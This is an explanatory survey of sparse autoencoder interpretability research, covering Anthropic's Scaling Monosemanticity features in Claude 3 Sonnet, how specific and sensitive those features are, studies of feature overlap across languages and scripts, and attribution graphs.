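The CLIP study examined neurons in an image model and found none that linked a word in Chinese or Arabic script to its meaning. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model that Anthropic's customers were already using. They examined dictionary features instead of neurons and found some that were active for the same thing in several scripts, in several programming languages and in pictures. Earlier work had applied sparse autoencoders to fairly small models, one with a single layer, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a model this large.

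### Three dictionaries for one layer

Each layer of Sonnet takes in a running total of activations, adds its own output, and passes the total to the next layer. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the total halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. This took less compute than training on the neurons inside a layer, because the total is a shorter list of numbers. The total also combines the parts of any feature computed across several earlier layers.

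"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports on sparse autoencoders of three sizes, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% uncaptured. Many features in the larger autoencoders were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

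| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live features (approx.) | Features for San Francisco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The last column shows how the single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary splits into narrower features as the dictionary grows. The number of features a concept has therefore depends partly on the dictionary size, which the researchers chose.

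Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. A concept was more likely to have its own feature if it appeared often in the training text. They estimated that finding a feature for something that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features. The model may still represent a missing borough by combining broader features, as CLIP does for most famous people.

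The researchers also checked whether the autoencoder had just rediscovered the model's neurons. They had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use the explanations to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by a researcher who had trained similar autoencoders, called 0.3 surprisingly high, since the best match in a simulation with random numbers did not reach 0.02. Real text has topics that make many units active together, so random numbers are probably too low a baseline, but the features may still be less independent of the neurons than *Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests.

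### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature, from the largest dictionary, has almost all of its strongest activations on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every language, this feature had the highest average activation in the dictionary. The Chinese and Russian names translate "golden" and "gate" and sound nothing like the English, so the feature cannot depend only on how the name is spelled or pronounced.

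The feature is also active when Sonnet is given pictures of the bridge. The researchers trained the autoencoder on text alone, so the connection between the picture and the name must come from Sonnet itself. Sonnet's activations for a picture of the bridge point partly in the same direction as its activations for text about the bridge.

This is good evidence that the connection exists, but it doesn't show how reliable the connection is. The researchers chose their pictures by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, and did not measure how often the feature is active on pictures of other things. Some features were active on many pictures regardless of content, so the researchers discarded every feature that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The bridge feature then ranked first for a picture of the bridge, ahead of two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco.

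To steer the model, Templeton and colleagues split the activations at each token into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the part it had missed. They changed one feature in the reconstruction, added the missed part back and let the later layers run as usual. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

The other features most active on the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge" included one for the word "bridge" in various languages, one for phrases that contain "Golden Gate", and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

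### The code-error feature

A feature for errors in code, from the smallest dictionary, is more abstract because the things it responds to share neither a name nor an appearance. The researchers first noticed it on a short Python function in which the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt". It was also active for the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in English walking directions, so it did not detect typos in general. It was active on division by zero and on a function call with an invalid argument, where nothing is misspelled. The researchers suspected that Sonnet had many other features for particular kinds of error, and they did not claim that this one covered every kind.

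When the feature was set to three times its maximum, Sonnet made up an error message for correct code. When it was set to minus five times its maximum, Sonnet read the code with the typo and predicted the result that correct code would have produced. With an extra Python prompt at the end of the input, Sonnet also rewrote the function without the typo, although this depended on the details of the input.

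Another feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers, including a function that only calls another function that adds. Setting this feature to five times its maximum activation made Sonnet read a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as one that adds them, and it answered 3. This is stronger evidence than the bridge experiment that the model uses such features, because the change affected a calculation and not just the topic Sonnet talked about.

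The code-error feature was not typical, however. Features for basic Python syntax also activated to some extent on Java, but not on Haskell, which is less similar to Python. Templeton and colleagues guessed that more abstract features would cover more programming languages, but the code-error feature was the only concrete example they had found.

Some features also connected text with distantly related pictures. One for security flaws in code was active on pictures of people getting past security measures. Another, for hidden "backdoors" in software, was active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. A hidden camera isn't a software backdoor, and the pictures alone don't show whether the feature represents something very abstract, such as concealed access, or a loose topic, as many of CLIP's neurons do.

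### Why the researchers measured specificity and not sensitivity

For a more systematic test, Templeton and colleagues chose four features because their descriptions were easy to check: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 activations of each feature on how well the text fitted the description, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clean fit. Because the researchers selected the features this way, the results don't represent the dictionary as a whole.

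Opus judged that text that strongly activated a feature fit the feature's description very well, but the scores fell as the activations got weaker. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other bridges and monuments, and the transit feature on instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through. Templeton and colleagues suggested that this might happen because the model uses a feature's strength to represent its confidence or how central an example is. It might also happen because the autoencoder separates features imperfectly, or because the description is slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations.

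Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of text about the concept, including text unlike anything known to activate the feature. A language model asked to write such text might produce only the obvious cases. A feature might also represent something narrower than its description, in which case it would correctly stay inactive on much of the text. The researchers left the problem for later work and offered only the Wikipedia sentences as a basic check.

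### The objection about names

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* mainly argues that a feature should not be named after its strongest activations. The post compares naming a feature this way to calling water "the drowning liquid". Judging by eye from Anthropic's graph, it estimates that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits less than 10% of that feature's activations. Opus scored the text at the median activation as irrelevant to the bridge.

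Researchers already knew that strong activations are easier to explain. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that descriptions of features scored significantly lower when tested only on randomly chosen activations than when the test included the strongest ones. The dictionary features still scored better than the alternatives tested, so the weak activations were not pure noise.

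The seriousness of the problem depends partly on how activations are counted. A reply to the post suggested weighting each activation by its strength. In an invented example, a feature has 1,000 activations, of which 80 have a strength of 10 and concern the bridge, while 920 have a strength of 0.5 and concern other things. The feature's name fits 8% of the activations by simple count, but 63% (800 out of 1,260) when they are weighted by strength.

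For some purposes, the simple count is what matters. The post gives the example of shutting down an AI system whenever its code-error feature is active. If most activations have nothing to do with errors, this would cause far too many false alarms. Raising the activation threshold would prevent many of them but would also miss some real errors.

### Do strong activations matter most?

Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about weak activations, because the strongest ones have the most effect on what the model does. This is nearly true by construction for any single feature, since an activation of 10 changes the running total 20 times as much as an activation of 0.5.

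Strength is a much worse guide when comparing different features. The researchers gave Sonnet a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The California feature had one of the largest effects but ranked 97th by activation. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and its effect was only 0.12. One therefore can't find the features behind an answer by looking for the most active ones. This doesn't refute the argument about single features, since the activation of a feature that ranks 97th may still be high for that feature.

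The steering experiments are limited in a different way, because interesting results usually required setting a feature to values it never reached in ordinary text. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what the feature's ordinary activations do, whether strong or weak. Templeton and colleagues suspected they needed such values because related features are normally active together, and they were changing only one. Ronge and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1, an openly available model, with public autoencoders. They too could extract features and steer with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context.

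The evidence is better for treating strong activations as a sign that a concept is present. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied concept vectors, which are directions that researchers usually fit to labelled examples of a concept they have chosen. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept clearly stood out from unrelated ones, but most pictures of a concept contained at least one token that did. In one collection of everyday photographs, detecting concepts from the strongest activations gave an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for asking the model directly. A high F1 score requires finding most instances of a concept with few false detections. Including activations below the concept's top 5–10% made detection worse.

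Ignoring weak activations can be the right choice, as long as the feature activates strongly somewhere whenever the concept appears. Researchers can aim for this when they fit a concept vector to labelled examples, but they name a dictionary feature only after it has been learned.

### How often do the features miss?

Two months after the original paper, three of its researchers, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson, published a first test of sensitivity in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They asked readers to treat it like preliminary results from a lab meeting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 short passages and rated how relevant each was to the same four concepts, on a scale from 0 to 10. Too few passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three features were inactive in most of the passages where their concept was present, even the highly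 relevant ones. For example, the brain-science feature was inactive throughout a passage Claude rated 10, on why nerve fibres do not grow through scar tissue.

This is a serious problem for the defence based on strong activations. The test counted a feature as active if its value rose above zero anywhere in the passage. A stricter threshold would have improved specificity, but it could only have increased the number of misses.

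Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) later found much higher sensitivity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, but they measured something different. Working mainly on Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, they took 15 passages that activate a feature and had a language model write ten similar ones without seeing any description of the feature. On average, 92–94% of the new passages activated the feature for dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and 85–87% did for dictionaries of a million.

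Those averages leave out the rare features and those that often stopped being active when Tian and colleagues shortened the text, which together made up 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. Even among the rest, 82 of the 1,347 features with high interpretability scores responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 to no more than a fifth. To check whether the new passages were poor examples, people compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of those 62 indistinguishable from the feature's known examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

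The two results are compatible if features are usually narrower than their descriptions. A feature can respond reliably to text like its examples and still miss most text about the broad topic in its description. Tian and colleagues saw signs of this in early experiments, where adding an automatic description to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports on a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues dictionary features, described as instructions for web development. Texts written from that description did not activate it, but texts about the programming language Dart and some of its components activated it strongly. Another feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

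Better descriptions would therefore fix some of the misses, but not those that Tian and colleagues measured without any description. One known cause of those is the sparsity penalty. If a dictionary has features for both algebra and mathematics, it can reduce the penalty by leaving the mathematics feature inactive whenever the algebra feature is active. Larger dictionaries have more narrow features, which may partly explain why their average sensitivity was lower. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests autoencoders on artificial data with 16,384 known features, which makes it possible to study such failures without relying on feature names.

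A group of features may cover a concept better than any one of them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that, in photographs of birds, several features together matched labelled attributes better than the best single feature, though even the combined features failed to match a rare attribute like purple underparts. In Sonnet, Anthropic found a feature that was active near the word "brain", often where the brain-science feature was not. But the researchers could not account for every clear example of a concept by combining features. They thought the dictionaries might, in the worst case, be missing part of what Sonnet knows about important topics.

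## How much of a model's internal representation is shared across languages?

Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature was active in every language they tried, but they had picked it from a dictionary of millions of features, so it doesn't show how common such features are. To measure that, researchers have compared everything active on a text with everything active on its translation. The results vary a lot with the model and the method, but most suggest that large models share a good part of their features between languages in the middle layers, and fewer near the input and output. The studies that seem to find each language, or even each alphabet, in its own part of the model mostly measured how a model represents which language a text is in. A model could do that and still represent meaning the same way across languages.

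### Measuring overlap

The usual measure is overlap, also known as Jaccard similarity. It is the number of features active on both texts, divided by the number active on at least one of them:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active on the two texts, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. The result is 0 if the texts have no active features in common and 1 if they activate exactly the same ones. Here is an invented example with very small sets:

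| Sentence | Active features | Overlap with the English sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The snow melted." | snow, melting, past tense, end of sentence, English text | 5/5 = 1 |
| "La neige a fondu." (the same in French) | snow, melting, past tense, end of sentence, feminine noun, French text | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |
| "La banque a fermé." ("The bank closed.") | bank, closing, past tense, end of sentence, feminine noun, French text | 2/9 ≈ 0.22 |

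The sentence about the bank still scores 0.22, because some features are active on almost any sentence in the past tense. An overlap of 0.57 therefore means little without the figure for unrelated texts. A translation is also unlikely to score 1, because a model that has to continue a text in French must represent that the text is French. Some features should therefore differ even if the model represents the meaning identically.

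In the overlap score, a weak activation counts as much as a strong one, although weak activations often have little to do with a feature's name. The score also depends on the dictionary, since a larger one may split a feature for snow into several narrower ones. Comparisons within a study are therefore much more informative than comparisons between studies.

### Anthropic's count on translated paragraphs

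In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made the best-known count of features shared across languages. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features across all the model's layers. They collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they calculated how much the sets of active features overlapped. As a baseline, they measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages.

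Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were shared much more. The usual explanation is that the first layers assemble pieces of words into meanings and the last layers turn meanings back into pieces of words. English and Chinese have almost no such pieces in common, so there is little for them to share in those layers.

Anthropic found that Haiku also shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese. These pairs are the better test because spelling can't explain much of their overlap. English and French have many words with the same or similar spelling, so a feature for a string of letters could be active on both.

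This comparison involved only two models, and each needs its own dictionary, so the dictionaries could account for part of the difference. Claude's translations may also follow the English wording more closely than a French or Chinese writer would, which would tend to raise the overlap in both models.

### Why does overlap grow with the length of the text?

In September 2025, Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee of Anthropic revisited these results and noticed that longer samples had higher overlap. They had two possible explanations. The score might include many activations unrelated to meaning, such as dictionary errors or features that track position in the text. Or the model might need some context before it represents a text in a way that several languages share.

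The first explanation is a serious worry, because the original count included any feature that was active even once. A feature that is active by accident on 1% of tokens has about a 10% chance of appearing in a text of 10 tokens, but a 95% chance in a text of 300. With enough such features, any two long texts would overlap heavily.

To distinguish between the explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee measured the overlap between the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, then between the last sentences. Last sentences are not longer than first ones on average, so accidental activations should affect both equally. The last sentences usually overlapped more. In unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more, which also fits the second explanation. At the start of a text, the model has little context and its features are fairly generic. By the end, they are specific to the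 subject, so the features of matching texts overlap more and those of unrelated texts overlap less.

Jermyn and Gurnee presented this result as preliminary. It is good evidence that context increases sharing, so a low overlap measured on short sentences may understate how much a model shares across languages on longer text. But the result doesn't rule out that accidental activations also inflate the scores of whole paragraphs.

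### Grammar in 23 languages

Whole-text counts include every active feature, whatever it represents. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked instead for the features that represent particular grammatical categories, such as plural, past tense and feminine gender. They used two open models of about the same size. Llama 3 8B was trained on text that was more than 90% English, whereas Aya 23 8B was built for 23 languages.

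For each category and language, the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect the category from the model's middle-layer activations. They then estimated how much each dictionary feature affected the classifier's answer and kept the 32 features with the largest effect. The overlap between languages reached 50% for some categories, which means two lists of 32 had about 21 features in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Lists for different categories overlapped by only 13.9% on average, so the features were not just ones that matter for every category. The lists for singular and masculine overlapped more, at 40.6%, probably because many languages mark both with a single ending or pronoun.

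When the researchers removed every feature that was on the lists of at least two languages, the classifiers' average accuracy on Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so this small group accounted for most of the drop.

Like the classifier that Goh and colleagues trained on CLIP's neurons, these classifiers were added to the model, which might not use the features in the same way. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also steered Llama while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They picked one shared feature per category and set it to a multiple of its highest observed value. This was often enough to turn, say, a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one, and it rarely changed other categories. For some categories one feature was not enough, and some features that strongly affected the classifiers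 had no similar effect on the model's translations.

Llama and Aya had much the same overlap, which is probably the most surprising result. Apparently a model doesn't need a balanced mix of languages to develop shared grammatical features. However, the researchers trained their dictionaries on mostly English text. They checked that the dictionaries could also reconstruct activations from other languages, but a dictionary trained on little Turkish may have few features for anything peculiar to Turkish, which could make the languages look more alike than they are.

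### Large differences between models

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) found that similar models can differ greatly in how much of their internal representation is shared across languages. They had five models solve school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept the problems that a model solved correctly in all six. They trained a dictionary for each layer, with 128 active features allowed per token. They then measured the fraction of active features that two languages shared at the same distance from the end of the solution.

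This fraction is always at least as high as the overlap. If two languages each have 128 active features and share half of them, the fraction is 50%, but the overlap is 64/192, or 33%. The last column converts the reported fractions to overlaps in the same way.

| Model | Fraction of active features shared | Approximate overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0.77–0.92 |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | from 11–15%, rising to 50–62% in deeper layers | from 0.06–0.08 to 0.33–0.45 |
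| Phi-3 mini | 1–17% | 0.01–0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 0.02–0.03 |

Some of this range may come from the method. Each model wrote its own solution in each language, so two solutions may be at different steps at the same distance from the end. The dictionaries were also trained on little text, which for Llama came from only 60 problems. At the other end of the range, some of Gemma's overlap could come from features active on nearly any maths solution. Still, it would be rash to assume that the figures for Claude apply to every model.

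Sharing in the Qwen models also kept rising towards the end of the network, whereas Anthropic found that it fell. This may be because Bogdanov and Huang used the running total of activations, which still contains what the middle layers added, while Anthropic's transcoder represents what each layer computes.

Bogdanov and Huang also tested whether shared features are interchangeable, by giving each one the value it had in another language and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. They trained a second set of dictionaries with an extra loss term that rewards similar features for the same problem in different languages. In Gemma, this made the languages look more alike in all 16 layers tested, but swapping the values changed the predictions more than it had with the first set in every layer. High overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature plays the same role in both languages.

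### Language-specific neurons and features

Another group of studies began from the opposite end and looked for units that respond to only one language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the standard way to find them. For each neuron they estimated how often it is active on text in each language, then calculated an entropy:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

- $k$ runs over the languages.
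- $p_k$ is how often the neuron is active in language $k$, rescaled so that the values for all languages add up to 1.

A neuron equally active in English, French and Chinese has $p=(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$ and an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three languages. A neuron active almost only in Chinese, with $p=(0.05, 0.05, 0.9)$, has an entropy of 0.39. The neurons with the lowest entropy count as language-specific.

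Tang and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 and to BLOOM, an open multilingual model. They disturbed the neurons selected for one language and measured how much worse the model predicted Wikipedia text in each of the others. A fairly small group of neurons, mostly in the early and late layers, strongly influenced which language the model wrote in, and manipulating them could change that language. Their location fits Anthropic's finding that the first and last layers of the network are the least shared across languages.

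Dictionary features can be language-specific too. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) found such features mostly in the middle and late layers, and used them to identify a text's language about as well as fastText, a standard tool for the job. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan et al., 2025) also found such features.

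In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) confirmed in several models that English has the fewest language-specific neurons. In some of these models, they found very high proportions of such neurons for languages with little training text, such as Quechua, Swahili and Tamil. They suggested that a model learns broad features from the large amount of English it sees, so that few neurons are specific to English.

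None of this shows how much of a model is language-specific, because researchers often set the cutoff as a fixed share. A rule that picks the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, for example, selects 1% in any model. These neurons are also compatible with shared meaning, since a model needs some way to keep track of the language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. They found highly similar features across languages, while the later layers of the same models produced output in a particular language, partly through a small set of features that were active very often.

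### Do languages occupy separate spaces?

*Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Basirat, 2025) found that each language increasingly occupies a space of its own in BLOOM and mGPT, two models that generate text. In mBERT and XLM-R, older models that fill in missing words, the languages were more mixed in the middle layers. The study used 1,000 sentences in 21 languages and measured the models' activations directly, without a dictionary.

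Basirat mainly tested whether a small classifier could identify the language from the activations at each layer. In BLOOM and mGPT, this became easier in deeper layers, as did identifying a word's language and part of speech together. Basirat took the second result as a sign that the models process grammar within separate spaces for each language.

Even if a classifier can tell languages apart from a model's activations, the model may still represent everything else the same way in each language. For example, a layer could consist of two numbers, one that is high for nouns and low for verbs in every language, and one that is 1 for English and −1 for French. A classifier could identify both the language and the part of speech without error, and a plot of the activations would show English and French in separate clusters, yet the layer would represent nouns the same way in both languages.

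Basirat also tested individual neurons by estimating how much each contributes to predicting the next word and checking whether this differs between languages. A large share differed significantly. In BLOOM, around 40–50% did even for languages absent from its training data, and more did for the others. But with roughly 15,000 to 28,000 tokens per language, very small differences can be statistically significant. Many neurons should also be expected to contribute differently because the next word in a French text, for example, is usually French.

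BLOOM and mGPT are small, at 1.7 and 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). If sharing grows with size, they may share less than newer models. Showing that they don't share meanings would require comparing the features active on translations with those active on unrelated sentences, as Anthropic did.

### One language in two alphabets

A translation changes the words, the grammar and often the alphabet at once, so it can't show which of these matters most. Serbian allows a cleaner test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, about equally often, and a simple rule converts one into the other without changing a word. Yet a language model splits the two versions into entirely different tokens.

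Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used this to test Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each of the 30 test sets had an original sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne used public dictionaries with 65,536 features to record which features were active on the last token of each sentence, then averaged the overlap over three or four layers per model. Where Karne gives two figures for a comparison, such as one for each direction, the table shows their average.

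| Comparison | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same sentence, different alphabets | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, same alphabet | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase, different alphabets | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentence, different alphabets | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Averaged over all models, the overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in both alphabets, 0.47 for a paraphrase in the other alphabet and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Paraphrases in the same alphabet averaged 0.54, so Karne concluded that changing the alphabet alters the active features less than changing the words does. This is true of the three larger models, but in the 1B model the two changes have about equal effects, and in the smallest model changing the alphabet has the larger effect.

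Model size has a larger effect than the first row alone shows, because the overlap for unrelated sentences falls by half while the overlap for the same sentence rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The gap between them grows from 0.08 in the smallest model, which barely distinguishes the same sentence in another script from an unrelated one, to a clear 0.44 in the largest. This agrees with Anthropic's comparison of Haiku with a smaller model, and it covers five model sizes instead of two.

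Karne argues that the paraphrases are evidence against the models having learned the connection by seeing the same Serbian texts published in both alphabets, because an original in one alphabet and its paraphrase in the other would rarely appear together in the training data. Their overlap is well above that of unrelated sentences in all but the smallest model. The overlap hardly changes with model size, and Karne tentatively suggests that this is because two effects cancel out. Larger models may be better at recognising the same content in another alphabet but also more sensitive to exact wording.

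The models also seem to have some features that are active for Serbian in either alphabet. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets had an average overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for a Serbian sentence and an unrelated English one.

Thirty sets of sentences is a small sample, and Google Translate produced the Serbian from English originals. Karne used only the last token of each sentence, which may be a full stop, the same character in both alphabets. A shared full stop can't explain the gap, because it would also raise the overlap for unrelated sentences. Karne did not test whether the models use the shared features.

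### Hindi in Latin letters

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the reverse in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They used a standard program to convert the same sentences in Hindi, Russian, Chinese and several other languages with non-Latin scripts into Latin letters. Then they compared the neurons and dictionary features for the native and romanized versions in two Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

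The overlap was mostly below 0.3, and between romanized text and English it was close to zero. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi changed most of the units. In the smallest Llama, the overlap between neurons rose somewhat in the middle layers but peaked at about 0.3, and the overlap between dictionary features stayed low throughout. Shuffling the words of a sentence made much less difference. Verma and colleagues concluded that these models organise their representations around the written form of a language and process different scripts in largely separate spaces.

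They also set selected neurons to their average values on English text while a model processed Hindi, and did the reverse for English. They had found some of these neurons only with native script and others with both versions. Replacing the values of the native-only neurons made the smallest Llama switch from Hindi to fluent English in many cases. In the 8B Llama, it raised perplexity on Hindi text, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, nearly eightfold.

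Replacing the neurons found with both versions changed the perplexity by only about 5%. These neurons may have similar values in both languages, as shared neurons should, or they may not matter much. The article describes neurons that are stable across scripts as necessary for generating text, but concludes in its appendix that representations not tied to a script are not causally important.

### Why the two studies disagree

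Karne compared all the features active on a sentence, while Verma and colleagues compared only units they had selected as language-specific with the entropy measure. To qualify, a dictionary feature had to be active in at least 98% of the examples in some language and on at least 10% of the tokens. A feature for snow or the Golden Gate Bridge could not qualify, because few sentences are about either. The selection therefore excluded nearly all the features that represent the meaning of a particular sentence.

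The remaining features mostly mark a text as Hindi or Russian. The study shows that many of these depend on the alphabet, whereas one might have expected an abstract feature for Hindi that is active in any script. This is little evidence of whether the models represent the content of the sentences separately. The near-zero overlap with English is also less striking than it looks, because the method favours units that are active in few languages. A unit selected for romanized Hindi will therefore rarely be selected for English.

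The selection also lowers the other scores. Verma and colleagues selected units separately for each version of the text, so a unit that just makes the cutoff in one version and just misses it in the other counts as a difference. Shuffling the words changes their order but not their spelling, and the overlap was still only about 0.60 in the larger Llama. That score is a better reference point than 1 for the romanized text, which scored about 0.25 in the same model and 0.11 in the smallest one.

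The models had also been trained on much less romanized text. Serbian is common in both alphabets, but people seldom write Japanese or Chinese the way a conversion program does. To examine this objection, Verma and colleagues tested how well the models could translate both versions into English. The table gives some of the models' scores, which measure similarity to a correct translation (higher is better).

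| Language | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanized | Gemma 2 9B, native | Gemma 2 9B, romanized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Verma and colleagues took these scores as evidence that the models understand romanized text but still process it separately. This is a fair argument for Russian, since the larger models translate romanized Russian almost as well as Cyrillic, and the researchers reported that the separation persisted there. For most of the other languages, the scores suggest that the models don't understand romanized text well. A model that can hardly translate romanized Japanese has probably not connected it with Japanese, so there is no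 reason to expect the two to activate the same features.

The studies therefore differ both in which features they compared and in how familiar the text was. Neither measured the combinations that would separate these two explanations:

| Text | All active features | Only language-specific features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serbian, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 | not measured |
| Hindi and others, native and romanized | not measured | mostly below 0.3 |

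To settle the matter, someone would need to fill in the whole table for one model with one set of dictionaries, and add a baseline of unrelated sentences and a row for Hindi in Latin letters as people actually type it. Verma and colleagues used the Dakshina collection to examine the effect of more natural romanization, but only as a supplement, because its texts don't match sentence by sentence.

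If the Serbian language-specific features are also largely separate for each alphabet, while the full set of features overlaps strongly for romanized Hindi, then the two studies disagree because they measured different features, and both are right about what they measured. If the full set overlaps for naturally typed Hindi but not for the program's version, the model's familiarity with the text is the better explanation, and training it further on the program's romanized text should increase the overlap. The claim that models process different scripts in separate spaces would gain support only if the full set's overlap stayed close to the unrelated baseline even for romanized text that the model translates well. Romanized Russian would be a good first test, because the larger models already handle it almost as well as Cyrillic.

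## Does the model compute with the features its languages share?

Even if a text and its translation activate many of the same features, the model may not use those features to produce its output. A feature for "small" might be active in English, French and Chinese while separate features in each language determine the output.

The most informative test is to record a feature's value on an English prompt, insert it while the model processes a French one, and check the answer. If nothing changes, the French computation probably doesn't depend on the feature. If the answer switches to English or becomes nonsense, the feature is specific to English. If the answer changes in meaning but stays in French, the feature has the same function in both languages.

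### How an attribution graph works

Around a hundred dictionary features may be active on a single token, so researchers first need to find the ones that matter. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method Anthropic used for this.

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and then a block of neurons processes the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate only the blocks of neurons. Each transcoder feature reads the running total at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's block and every later block. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a "replacement model", which is easier to study but less accurate. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding prompts where the next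 token was obvious.

For any one prompt, the researchers make up the difference by adding back whatever the transcoder missed, as error terms that nobody can interpret. They also record how much each token took from each earlier token through attention, and hold those amounts fixed. The input to each feature is then a simple sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

- $h_t$ is the total input to feature $t$, which becomes active if this is high enough.
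- $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$. The sum also includes the tokens of the prompt and the error terms.
- $w_{s\to t}$ is how strongly $s$ affects $t$ on this prompt.

If an antonym feature has an activation of 4, and its connection to a feature for saying "large" has a weight of 0.5, the antonym feature adds 2 to the other feature's input. An attribution graph draws each such contribution as an arrow, from the words of the prompt through the features to the next token. The full graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

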